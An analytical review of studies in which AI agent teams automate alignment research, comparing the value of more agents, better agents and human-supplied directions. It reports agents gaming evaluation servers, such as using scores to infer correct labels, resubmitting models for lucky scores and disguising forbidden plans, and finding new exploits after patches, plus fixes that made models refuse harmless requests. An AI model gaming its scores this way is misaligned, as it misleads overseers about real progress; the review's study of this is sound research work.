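Earlier development runs, whose results Wen and colleagues describe as preliminary, offer some evidence on whether agents can supply the variety themselves. Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, and agents working from it made much less progress. The ideas were heavily skewed toward a few approaches, again including self-training, and more sampling and debate only reduced the skew. However, the ideas were also much more specific than the human directions, and many that sounded sensible didn't work in practice. Agents that had committed to them wasted time they could have spent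 responding to early failures.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports similar crowding among agents that improved scientific machine-learning models. The agents proposed diverse ideas at first, but once they found something that worked, they fell back on testing many settings and combining models. They were also poor judges of their own originality, and repeatedly presented a standard way of adjusting the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.

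The main weakness of the comparison between directed and undirected agents is that it has only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling the agents within each team, but these intervals don't show how much a second team would have differed. The agents also read each other's findings, so they are not independent. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) found in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often leveled off at quite different scores, and that the differences persisted after much more computing. The gap between the two teams could therefore be partly luck, although it is large.

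Cai and colleagues also helped stuck agents without giving them human ideas. They periodically split an agent into several copies that kept its files but started with an empty chat history. After a fixed time, they continued from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this gave an average normalized score 44% higher than running separate agents and keeping the best, with the same total compute. Some plateaus that look like a shortage of insight may therefore come from how people organize the agents' work.

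It is also unclear how general the benefit of human directions is, since Chen and colleagues later found none on other alignment problems.

### What the agents invented

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods their agents found. The table gives the main idea of each and its PGR on the chat task.

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Find a pattern in the student's activations that distinguishes better replies, favor examples where it agrees with the teacher, then reward confident answers that don't depend on the order of the replies | 0.93 |
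| EM posterior | Estimate how likely each weak label is to be right, and train on the corrected labels | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best match how the student groups similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Train first on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trust the labels on examples that the student learns easily, and soften many of the others | 0.62 |

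The EM posterior method is one example of how the agents used the student's own knowledge to correct the teacher. Before any training, the method first prompts the student to pick the better reply in each pair. It uses several prompts and shows the replies in both orders, because a preference that changes with wording or order is less reliable.

Next, it estimates how often the weak teacher is right on different kinds of pairs. It has no correct labels to check against, so it uses clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. It chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

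The method then combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right on 60% of such pairs, the chance that A is better is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

and the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right on 90% of such pairs, the chance falls to 0.31 and the teacher's label mostly stands. Finally, the student trains on these probabilities. Its improved predictions replace its original opinions, and the method revises the labels and trains again, for two rounds in all.

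This is a sensible method, but its parts are familiar to statisticians. The MDL curriculum is even closer to existing work, because the two researchers had already tuned a method that trains only on the teacher's confident labels. The agents' version adds a second stage of training on all the labels. It scored 0.68, while nothing the researchers tried scored above 0.23.

If that difference is real, careful work on a known idea can be very valuable, which supports the labor view. Wen and colleagues say that in machine learning, even the right idea depends on getting many details right. But the agents had many more chances to find a version that suited the test, so part of the difference could come from selection. The highest-scoring method in the table also averages the predictions of 16 trained models, so some of its advantage may come from the extra compute.

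Wen and colleagues tracked the length of the agents' code and had Claude rate its complexity. Both rose with the score early on, then stayed about level while the score continued to improve, so the agents didn't raise their scores just by adding more tricks to a method.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. They found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some used regularities in the data to predict answers without the weak teacher. Others kept whichever random variation of a model happened to score best, or used the scores to work out some of the correct labels.

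None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions stopped the exploits only when the limit was extreme, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and kept using exploits. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

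Even if no agent cheated, the chat test was not a true held-out test because the agents could see their scores, so the best score could be partly luck. To estimate how much, suppose the test has 1,000 questions, the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, and 100 equally good methods each have a true accuracy of about 80%. The standard error of one score is then about 0.06 in PGR. The highest of the 100 scores would be about 0.16 too high if the methods' errors were independent, and less if they made similar mistakes. That is enough to distort a ranking of the agents' methods, but it is much smaller than the gain of 0.74 over the human baseline.

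### How far the gains carried over

For a stronger test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to the math and coding tasks, which the agents had not optimized for in the chat run. They could adjust settings but not change the methods.

The best method kept nearly all its advantage on math, with a PGR of 0.94, and about half of it on code, where its PGR of 0.47 was still twice the human baseline. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on math but a negative one on code, meaning the student ended up worse than its teacher. This method relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for math.

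These results make it very unlikely that the chat score came only from luck or cheating. They don't show whether the methods would work on larger models, because all three tasks used the same teacher and student.

Wen and colleagues made one attempt at a larger scale, applying the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems and data on which replies people find helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't draw out those preferences well, because they asked the model for a one-word choice without letting it reason first.

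The technical report identifies this method as the one that scored 0.78 on chat, well below the best, although Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production", but one trial of one method can't establish that the agents' discoveries fail on large models. Still, the 800 hours had not yet produced a measurable improvement in a model that people use, and such an improvement would be closer to useful output than a high PGR on a small model.

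The failure also suggests caution about quick, small-scale experiments in general. Testing on small models made the agents' labor productive, but it also favored methods that suit small models. Wen and colleagues say that directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on these models but might work on more capable ones, so the agents may have abandoned good ideas because the test models were too weak.

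### Evaluation as the next bottleneck

Anthropic says only that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, while Wen and colleagues think the shift is already under way.

The researchers' own experience partly supports this. They put substantial effort into making the three tasks hard to game, but the agents found so many ways around the math and coding tasks that the researchers used only the chat task for hill-climbing. On math and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data did well even on test questions from outside the training sources, so the usual check would have missed them. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. The hard part was building a score worth optimizing. Their remedy is to have agents optimize over several domains at once and then test the results on entirely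 new data.

However, the researchers chose this problem because it already had a score. Once agents can optimize a score well, its quality will almost certainly become the next limit, and the experiment can't show how often alignment problems reach that stage. The undirected team also made considerably less progress because it lacked nine short suggestions, so having research directions still mattered. Clark calls proposing directions the only meaningful role that people played, but people also chose the problem, built the tests and caught the cheating.

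Even a score that nobody could game might not measure anything important. Bowkis and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of early automation, when people still judge whether a score measures something important. Several of the agents' methods weigh the student's answers against the teacher's, as when the student overruled a teacher that was right 60% of the time. This is reasonable when the student is a small model that isn't trying to mislead anyone. If a highly capable model were trying to mislead its human supervisors, a method that let it overrule them could make matters worse, and a higher PGR on chat replies would not reveal the problem.

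Agents have also done much worse on research without a score. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running the later Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. But both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped them.

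## Agent teams on ten measurable alignment failures

Wen and colleagues tested two teams on one problem, so either team's result could have been luck. Chen and colleagues gave agents ten problems and repeated parts of the experiment with one thing changed, such as the agents' starting ideas or the training methods they could use. Their study therefore provides some of the most direct evidence on how much extra labor and extra ideas each help.

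The paper first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title of the later version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The later version also adds "largely" to the claim that the agents' methods preserve a model's other abilities. The main results are the same in both versions.

### How the teams worked

Each failure had its own team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents and its own open model, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, for the team to repair. The deception team worked on Gemma 2 2B, which can correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital but may give a different answer if a user offers a tip for one they would like better.

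Four other agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey with a recipe for each published method. The team then worked for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the team's leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

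As in the weak-to-strong study, the score on each benchmark was the share of a gap that the method closed. Here the gap was between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method therefore had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. Closing 80%, 50% and 20% of three gaps gives a score of 43%, but closing 90%, 60% and 0% gives zero.

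Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. For each failure, they hid one benchmark from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They also audited the selected methods with Petri, which is a more independent test than the hidden benchmark because it wasn't used to choose them.

### Gains on every failure

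The table shows how much of the gap the agents' best method closed on the benchmarks they optimized for. The last column gives the highest score of any human idea, including ideas that failed the capability check.

| Failure | Agents' best method | Highest human score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% |
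| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | 40% | No ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost all the Petri audits, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behavior and didn't just exploit quirks of the benchmarks.

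But the fixes also made all ten models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The fix for reward hacking, which has the highest score in the table, also lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems by 10 points. The fixes still passed the capability check because it uses only 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

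On average, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its attempts, so four times as many attempts raised the best score by about 25%. This gives an elasticity of ln(1.25)/ln(4), or about 0.16, for the later part of a run. Like the weak-to-strong curve, it describes one team over time, and it includes the effect of extra GPU time.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

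The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted a plan and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents saw every score, and their result is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The geometric mean also heavily penalizes untested ideas, since one small mistake on one benchmark can reduce the total to zero. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero.

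The size of the agents' lead depends heavily on which results one compares. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average, while human ideas closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, but the human figure averages six single attempts. Comparing the best result from each side gives a much smaller lead, with 82% for agents and 68% for human ideas.

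The agents outperformed the human ideas without working far more hours. Five agents working for 6.4 hours supply 32 agent-hours, while the researchers could spend up to 240 hours on seven failures, or about 34 hours per failure. But at $4 an hour, the agents' 32 hours cost about $130, plus the GPUs, while 34 hours of the researchers' time would cost about $5,100. The agents also had the advantage of being able to learn from their mistakes.

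### Human ideas as starting points

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 new teams that each started from one of the 30 human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if another approach clearly worked better. The two groups reached similar scores.

In this experiment, all five agents on a team had the same seed idea. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues also ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven in which each agent had a different idea. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the uncertainty.

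The different seeds widened the search at first. Idea diversity, measured across eight families of methods, started at 1.9 bits for teams seeded with five ideas and 1.5 bits for teams seeded with one. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the diversity of a team that takes ten of its last eleven methods from the same family.

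The methods for deception suggest that seeds added little partly because agents would have found the core ideas anyway. The best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it. The researcher concentrated the training on questions where the model had given in. The agent used pairs of passages that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting everything.

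Human ideas may still be useful to agents. Every team, seeded or not, read the survey of published methods, nearly all of which presumably came from people. Chen and colleagues say their experiment tests only whether a person or an agent should choose the direction.

### Why directions helped in one study and not the other

In the weak-to-strong study, the team with suggested directions did much better than the team without them. Several differences between the studies could explain why human guidance helped there but not here.

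The problems differ in how well the obvious approach works. For a familiar failure like sycophancy, agents can improve the leading published method, so they lose little by converging on it. Across the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely a team searched and how well it did. In weak-to-strong supervision, published methods worked poorly even after careful tuning, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches.

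The guidance also differed. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a vague direction and left it to invent a method, while Chen and colleagues gave agents a complete plan to implement first. Some of these plans were poor starting points. The best human idea for jailbreaks closed 10% of the gap, while an unguided team closed 67%. In Wen and colleagues' early trials, specific ideas written by Claude also slowed agents down.

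Variety also lasted longer in the weak-to-strong study, where the directed agents kept pursuing different approaches, while Chen and colleagues' agents quickly converged on whatever led the leaderboard. The experiment with five seeds therefore shows that different starting points don't keep a team diverse, but it hardly tests whether lasting diversity would help.

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing that when they let agents train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. On sycophancy, the best score rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the Petri audit and was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the score stayed at 41% while the audit result improved a lot. Forcing agents away from their usual ideas can therefore help, but with one run per failure we can't say how often. Both winning methods were rated more surprising than the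 human ideas for the same failures, so these agents can at least produce unusual methods when asked.

Chen and colleagues' 60 runs are much stronger evidence than one team of each kind, but only about familiar failures. The most likely explanation is that directions help when agents keep following them and the default approach is weak. Researchers could check this by running several teams on both kinds of problem and confining some agents to separate families of methods for the whole run. The two studies also used different models, and the newer model may need less guidance.

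### What a missing idea costs

In the sycophancy task, Chen and colleagues restricted which training methods the agents could use. An idea that agents are forbidden to use affects their results in much the same way as an idea they never think of.

In plain fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. One team could use only this method with existing public data, and another could use it with any data it built itself. A third team could also use self-distillation, which trains the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. For example, the copy can answer a question without seeing the user's opinion while the model in training sees it, which teaches the model to ignore the opinion. The table also shows two of the individual benchmarks, one on feedback about a user's work and one on social sycophancy.

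| What the agents could use | Overall score | Feedback benchmark | Social benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning, any data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| Self-distillation added, any data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| No restriction | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The team limited to plain fine-tuning, but allowed any data, proposed the most methods and finished last. Allowing one more training objective quadrupled the score. If the elasticity of the score with respect to attempts were 0.16, as in the later part of an average run, getting the same increase from extra attempts alone would take roughly 7,000 times as many, so no realistic amount of labor would have made up for the missing idea.

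But the idea was missing only because of the rules. In the main run, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy used some form of self-distillation, following published work. The agents often combined it with activation steering, which shifts the internal activity of a copy of the model away from sycophancy to make that copy a better teacher. The right idea was essential but not scarce, because agents could read about it.

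The geometric mean makes the benefit look larger than most scales would. On the feedback benchmark, adding self-distillation raised the result from 37.0% to 61.9%, which is less than double. The overall score quadrupled mainly because plain fine-tuning had almost no effect on the social benchmark. Chen and colleagues also ran each restriction only once and did not test the resulting methods on the hidden benchmark or with Petri.

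Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' working environment, again on sycophancy. Over the first 150 scored methods, the normal team closed 23.3% of the gap, and a team whose members couldn't see each other's results closed 17.1%. Without internet access, a team with the literature survey closed 29.4% and a team without the survey closed 20.7%. Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same setup vary by more than these differences, so the results are only weak evidence that sharing results and reading earlier work help. The team with the survey but no internet access also beat the normal team by six points, which is hard to explain except by luck.

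Compute limited the agents' ideas too. Only two of 1,601 methods in the main runs used reinforcement learning, because it rarely fits into 30 minutes on one GPU. More agents under the same limit would probably have rarely used it either.

### A week of work on larger models

Chen and colleagues used larger target models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, for two longer runs. In each run, twelve agents with eight GPUs each spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior together. Petri provided the score. Agents optimized the geometric mean of the gaps closed on the behaviors that improved, multiplied by the share of behaviors that improved. The table gives the best score from methods that passed all the checks.

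| Target model | 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days | End of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.2% | 17.1% | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2% | 20.2% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Between the first day and the end of the week, the GLM team's total working time grew sevenfold and its best score rose by 26%, an elasticity of about 0.12. The Qwen team nearly doubled its score between the first and third days, an elasticity of about 0.59, but none of the 112 submissions it made in its last 80 hours (960 agent-hours) beat its earlier best.

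One GLM submission reached 48.0%, more than twice the winner's score, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. Every submission that scored between the winner and this one failed the same check. The agents found many ways to make the model safer by making it less helpful, but no way to make it much safer while keeping it as helpful. That looks more like a shortage of ideas than of labor, although no such method may exist for these models.

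Both winners barely passed the refusal check. The Qwen winner's confidence interval started at 1.004, and Chen and colleagues would have rejected the winner if the interval had started above 1.005. When agents make hundreds of attempts against a fixed limit, the winner is likely to be close to it and may have passed partly by luck.

### Many methods for one benchmark

The main runs used several benchmarks per failure because agents might otherwise learn to pass one particular test. Chen and colleagues checked this with three teams of eight agents that tried to improve jailbreak resistance as measured by a single benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, of which 453 reached training and scoring.

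All three teams succeeded on their own benchmarks, where a typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap. But each team's winning method changed the average score by less than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on three related benchmarks that the team had not optimized for. In the main experiment, five agents with three benchmarks tried only about 150 methods, and their fix also worked on the hidden test. Better measurement helped much more here than eight times as many proposals.

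This is the pattern that a limit on evaluation should produce.

A single hidden test would not always reveal that a method generalizes poorly. On prompt injection, one team's method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the team optimized and 69.4% on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark in the main study. But it closed 2.0% on a third benchmark and did worse than the untrained model on a fourth.

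Agents also tried to cheat, though less successfully than in the weak-to-strong study. They had to submit a trained model, so they couldn't send in answers and use the scores to work out the correct labels. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these methods became a reported winner. But Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the final review for cheating, so the reviewer may have missed tricks that a different model would notice.

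### From the middle of the leaderboard to the top

Even with several benchmarks, the last gains on the leaderboard may have achieved little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri audits on each. The audits are scored from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
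|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the winning method improved the score by 6.6 points, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard improved it by 6.2. On deception, the winner was no better than the middle method. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.6 points, so the winners could still be slightly better.

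Chen and colleagues offer three explanations. The benchmarks may produce only so much general improvement, and further gains could be specific to the tests. The models may also be close to the safest behavior they can reach, since they are small and each method trains for only 30 minutes. Or the returns may follow a logarithmic curve that only looks flat above the middle.

For prompt injection, the limit may be the audit scale, because 2.1 is already close to the best possible score of 1. That can't explain deception, where even the winner scored 5.7. For deception, the model may be too small, or the benchmarks may have stopped measuring what the audit measures. Repeating the search on a larger model would help separate these two explanations. If the winner then clearly beat the middle method in the audit, the small model was probably the limit. If it didn't, the benchmarks would be the more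 likely cause. Adding new benchmarks to the original search would also help test this.

The value of the later hours of a search is hard to judge until somebody runs such tests. Those hours clearly raised benchmark scores, but the two audits provide little evidence that they made the models safer.

### Training a production model

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 scores slightly lower than Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 compared with 158), so this was a small test of whether a weaker model can help align a stronger one.

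The agent could choose training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 datasets, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data.

This went better than the production trial in the weak-to-strong study, where a method that agents had developed on small models gave no measurable gain. One likely reason is that Sonnet 5's scores came from testing the model it was trying to improve. Agents may be much more useful when they can experiment directly on the final model, but each attempt then needs far more compute.

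Anthropic's claim that the dataset is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure overstates the achievement, because production training has to cover much more than ten failures. The agent also optimized against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and 65% is the best result from more than 50 tries. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning that models may go through afterwards. The trial shows that an agent can quickly find data that greatly improves a capable model's audit scores, but not that this data can match Anthropic's alignment training.

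### An earlier agent with a fixed method

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent for the same kind of repair. People had chosen the training method, which was mainly plain fine-tuning, and the agent searched for good data and settings to use with it.

A3 starts from one example of bad behavior. It proposes hypotheses about which requests cause the problem and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each hypothesis. The harmless requests teach the model not to refuse everything. A3 then trains the model repeatedly, adjusting the data mixture and the settings after each result.

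On Qwen 2.5 7B, A3 reduced the sycophancy rate on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42% and raised a political neutrality score from 46% to 70%, with little change in general ability. In a comparison on jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many requests as they needed and trained on the tenth that caused the worst answers. This method left a failure rate of 12.7% on unfamiliar requests, well above their target of 5%. They think A3 did better because it used each result to decide what to try next and kept adjusting the balance between harmful and harmless requests.

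A3's result on sycophancy agrees fairly well with Chen and colleagues' results for plain fine-tuning. A3 reduced sycophancy from 68% to 42%, which closes 38% of the gap to zero. Chen and colleagues' two restricted teams closed 37% and 41% on their feedback benchmark, which comes from the same set of sycophancy tests. Those teams scored only 4.5% and 6.0% overall because plain fine-tuning hardly improved the social benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues did not use. A3 may have been close to the limit of its training method, though its own results don't show this.

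A3 also worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where the settings that Zhang and colleagues had tuned by hand for Qwen reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by devoting 85% of the training data to ordinary tasks, but the failure rate then fell by only a little over two percentage points. More such adjustment might have helped slightly, but Zhang and colleagues instead recommend including safety data in the model's general training from the start, which the agent could not do.

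## More agents compared with more capable agents

Most progress with research agents comes from using more agents and better agents at the same time, as happened between the Wen et al. and Chen et al. studies. A laboratory needs to know how much each contributes, because it can buy more agents today but has to wait for better ones.

### Separating the terms

For fairly small changes, growth in useful output is roughly the sum of three parts:

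change in ln(output) = ε_N × change in ln(number) + ε_q × change in ln(capability) + ε_K × change in ln(compute)

If every agent works the same hours, ε_N is the labor elasticity. The other two elasticities measure how output responds to the capability of each agent and to the compute available for experiments. The compute used to run the agents counts here as part of the cost of labor.

Suppose a lab goes from 10 agents to 40, switches to a model twice as capable, and doubles its GPUs. All the numbers in this table are invented.

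| Input | Increase | Change in ln(input) | True elasticity | Contribution to ln(output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 4 times | 1.39 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Capability | 2 times | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Compute | 2 times | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Total | | | | 0.97 |

Output rises by a factor of 2.6. If the laboratory attributes all of this to the number of agents, it calculates a labor elasticity of 0.97/1.39, or 0.70, when the true value is 0.2. Correcting for the GPUs but not the better model lowers the estimate only to 0.60. With that estimate, the laboratory would expect another fourfold increase in agents to multiply output by 2.3, but it would actually multiply output by 1.3.

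Estimating each input's elasticity requires changing the inputs separately. If every upgrade quadruples the number of agents and doubles the other two inputs, a hundred upgrades provide no more information about those elasticities than one does.

Capability also has no natural unit. If an index has no meaningful zero, "twice as capable" depends on where the scale starts. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the same team with an old model and then a new one, and reporting the ratio of the two outputs. That ratio is then the capability term for that upgrade.

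| What stays fixed | What varies | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model, GPU budget, hours per agent | Number of agents | The labor elasticity |
| Number of agents, GPU budget | Model | The gain from the better model |
| Model, total agent-hours | One agent in sequence or several in parallel | Whether dividing the work helps |
| Total spending | Model, and so how many agents the money buys | Which is the better purchase |
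| GPU budget | Number and model, in every combination | Both effects, and whether one changes the other |

### When more agents can replace a better one

The number of weaker agents needed to match a better one depends heavily on the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly in 82% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time does so in only 1.2%. The weaker agent would need about 147 attempts to match one attempt by the stronger agent, even if somebody could always recognize a correct result. With 40 steps, it would need about 8,300. If the weaker agent can never do one of the steps, no number of attempts is enough.

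If somebody can check each step, however, three weaker agents could each attempt it, and at least one would get it right 99.2% of the time. They would finish all 20 steps correctly in 85% of attempts, slightly more often than the stronger agent, for only three times the labor. More agents can therefore replace better ones much more easily where people can verify intermediate results, but such verification is often difficult in alignment research.

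Finding security bugs is closer to the favorable case because each bug can be checked separately. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects, and a separate agent judged what they found. The agents found 266 bugs when running Claude Mythos Preview and 41 when running Opus 4.8. New bugs appeared at a roughly constant rate, which implies an elasticity near 1 with respect to work over that range. If that rate held, Opus 4.8 would need about six and a half times as much work to find 266 bugs. But Opus 4.8 may be unable to find some of the bugs that Mythos found, however long it searches.

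### Dividing a fixed budget of work

A laboratory can give its whole budget to one agent or divide it among several. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls these options scaling up and scaling out.

In a simple version of the problem, one agent's output grows with its hours to the power b, and N agents working equal hours produce N^a times as much as one, so that a is the labor elasticity. Dividing B hours equally among N agents then gives

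N^a × (B/N)^b = B^b × N^(a − b)

Dividing the work among more agents helps only if a, the exponent on the number of agents, is larger than b, the exponent on the length of each run. An experiment at equal budgets therefore measures the difference between the two exponents. A positive result doesn't show that the labor elasticity is high, because it may only mean that long runs stall. If b is 0.16, as in the later part of Chen and colleagues' runs, and a is 0.3 (an invented value), four agents will produce 21% more than one agent in the same total hours.

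Cai and colleagues compared one agent with four agents that split the same total budget equally, using the same model within each task. The 13 tasks included packing shapes, breaking a cipher and tracing groundwater pollution. They are stand-ins here, since nobody has published a similar test on alignment problems. The single agent averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best of the four averaged 0.54. The four agents did better on nine tasks and worse on three. On the cipher task they scored 141 points compared with 155 for the single agent, perhaps because that task rewards one long effort.

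Cai and colleagues' fork-and-flush method, which periodically splits an agent into fresh copies, averaged 0.78. On 11 of the tasks, they also tested copying the agent and clearing its history separately. A single agent scored 0.45. Clearing its history raised the score to 0.55, copying it without clearing the history raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Some of the benefit of parallel agents therefore seems to come from starting without old assumptions, which a laboratory can also do with one agent by clearing its history.

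In one run on a packing problem, three of the four fresh copies stayed with the existing approach. The fourth switched to a very different one, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single agents.

The formula at the start of this section has no term for how agents organize their work, yet here organization raised the score by two thirds with the same model and budget. If a study changes the number of agents and their organization together, its estimate of ε_N will include both effects.

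The value of extra attempts also depends on how capable the model is. Keeping the best of several results helps only if the results differ. Cai and colleagues measured this variation on logic puzzles of increasing size, using three sizes of the Qwen 3.5 model. Repeated runs gave similar results when the puzzles were either easy or hopeless for a model, and differed most when the model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver. A better model could therefore make extra agents more valuable on a problem that used to be hopeless, and less valuable on one that has become easy.

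### Single agents and teams with two models

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, each as a single Codex agent and as a team under a leader that shares findings between members. Each team member had as much time as the single agent, so the teams had more labor and more compute. Higher scores are better except in the perplexity row, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

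| Task | Luna alone | Luna team | Astra alone | Astra team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up GPU code | 1.74× | 2.30× | 6.28× | 8.59× |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 11.3 | 35.5 | 81.1 | 81.3 |
| Self-distillation | 44.2% | 55.8% | 51.9% | 57.5% |
| Designing agent swarms | 53.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Choosing training data (perplexity) | 572 | 423 | 377 | 341 |
| Improving a coding agent's software | 75.3% | 77.5% | 85.4% | 87.6% |

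On GPU code, the team improved the result by about a third with either model, so the effects of team and model multiplied, as the formula assumes. On jailbreaks, the one clear alignment problem, the team tripled Luna's score but barely changed Astra's, which may already have been close to the best possible. An experiment on jailbreaks would therefore have shown a large return to extra agents if it had used only Luna, and almost no return if it had used only Astra.

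The Luna team beat a single Astra agent on two of the six tasks, so more agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model. But all four scores on the swarm test are multiples of 1/15. If the test had only 15 questions, the Luna team beat Astra by one question. Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs, so small differences in the table could be luck.

They also compared three kinds of four-agent team on four GPU-code problems. Luna failed on one problem in all three arrangements, while Astra solved it every time. This is weak evidence that no number of Luna agents could solve that problem, because twelve agents that each had an independent 20% chance of success would all fail about 7% of the time.

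Sharing findings made Astra's code faster on all four problems, but it made Luna's slower on two of the three it could solve. Both models did best when the agents shared findings and had specialized roles. The roles may have kept the agents from all trying the same approach, as the directions did in the weak-to-strong study. However, Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how varied the approaches were.

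A study of business and software tasks shows how a team's advantage can come from something other than its labor. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to Claude models working alone or as a team. They then fitted an equation with an interaction term:

score = task average + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer model + β₃ × team × newer model

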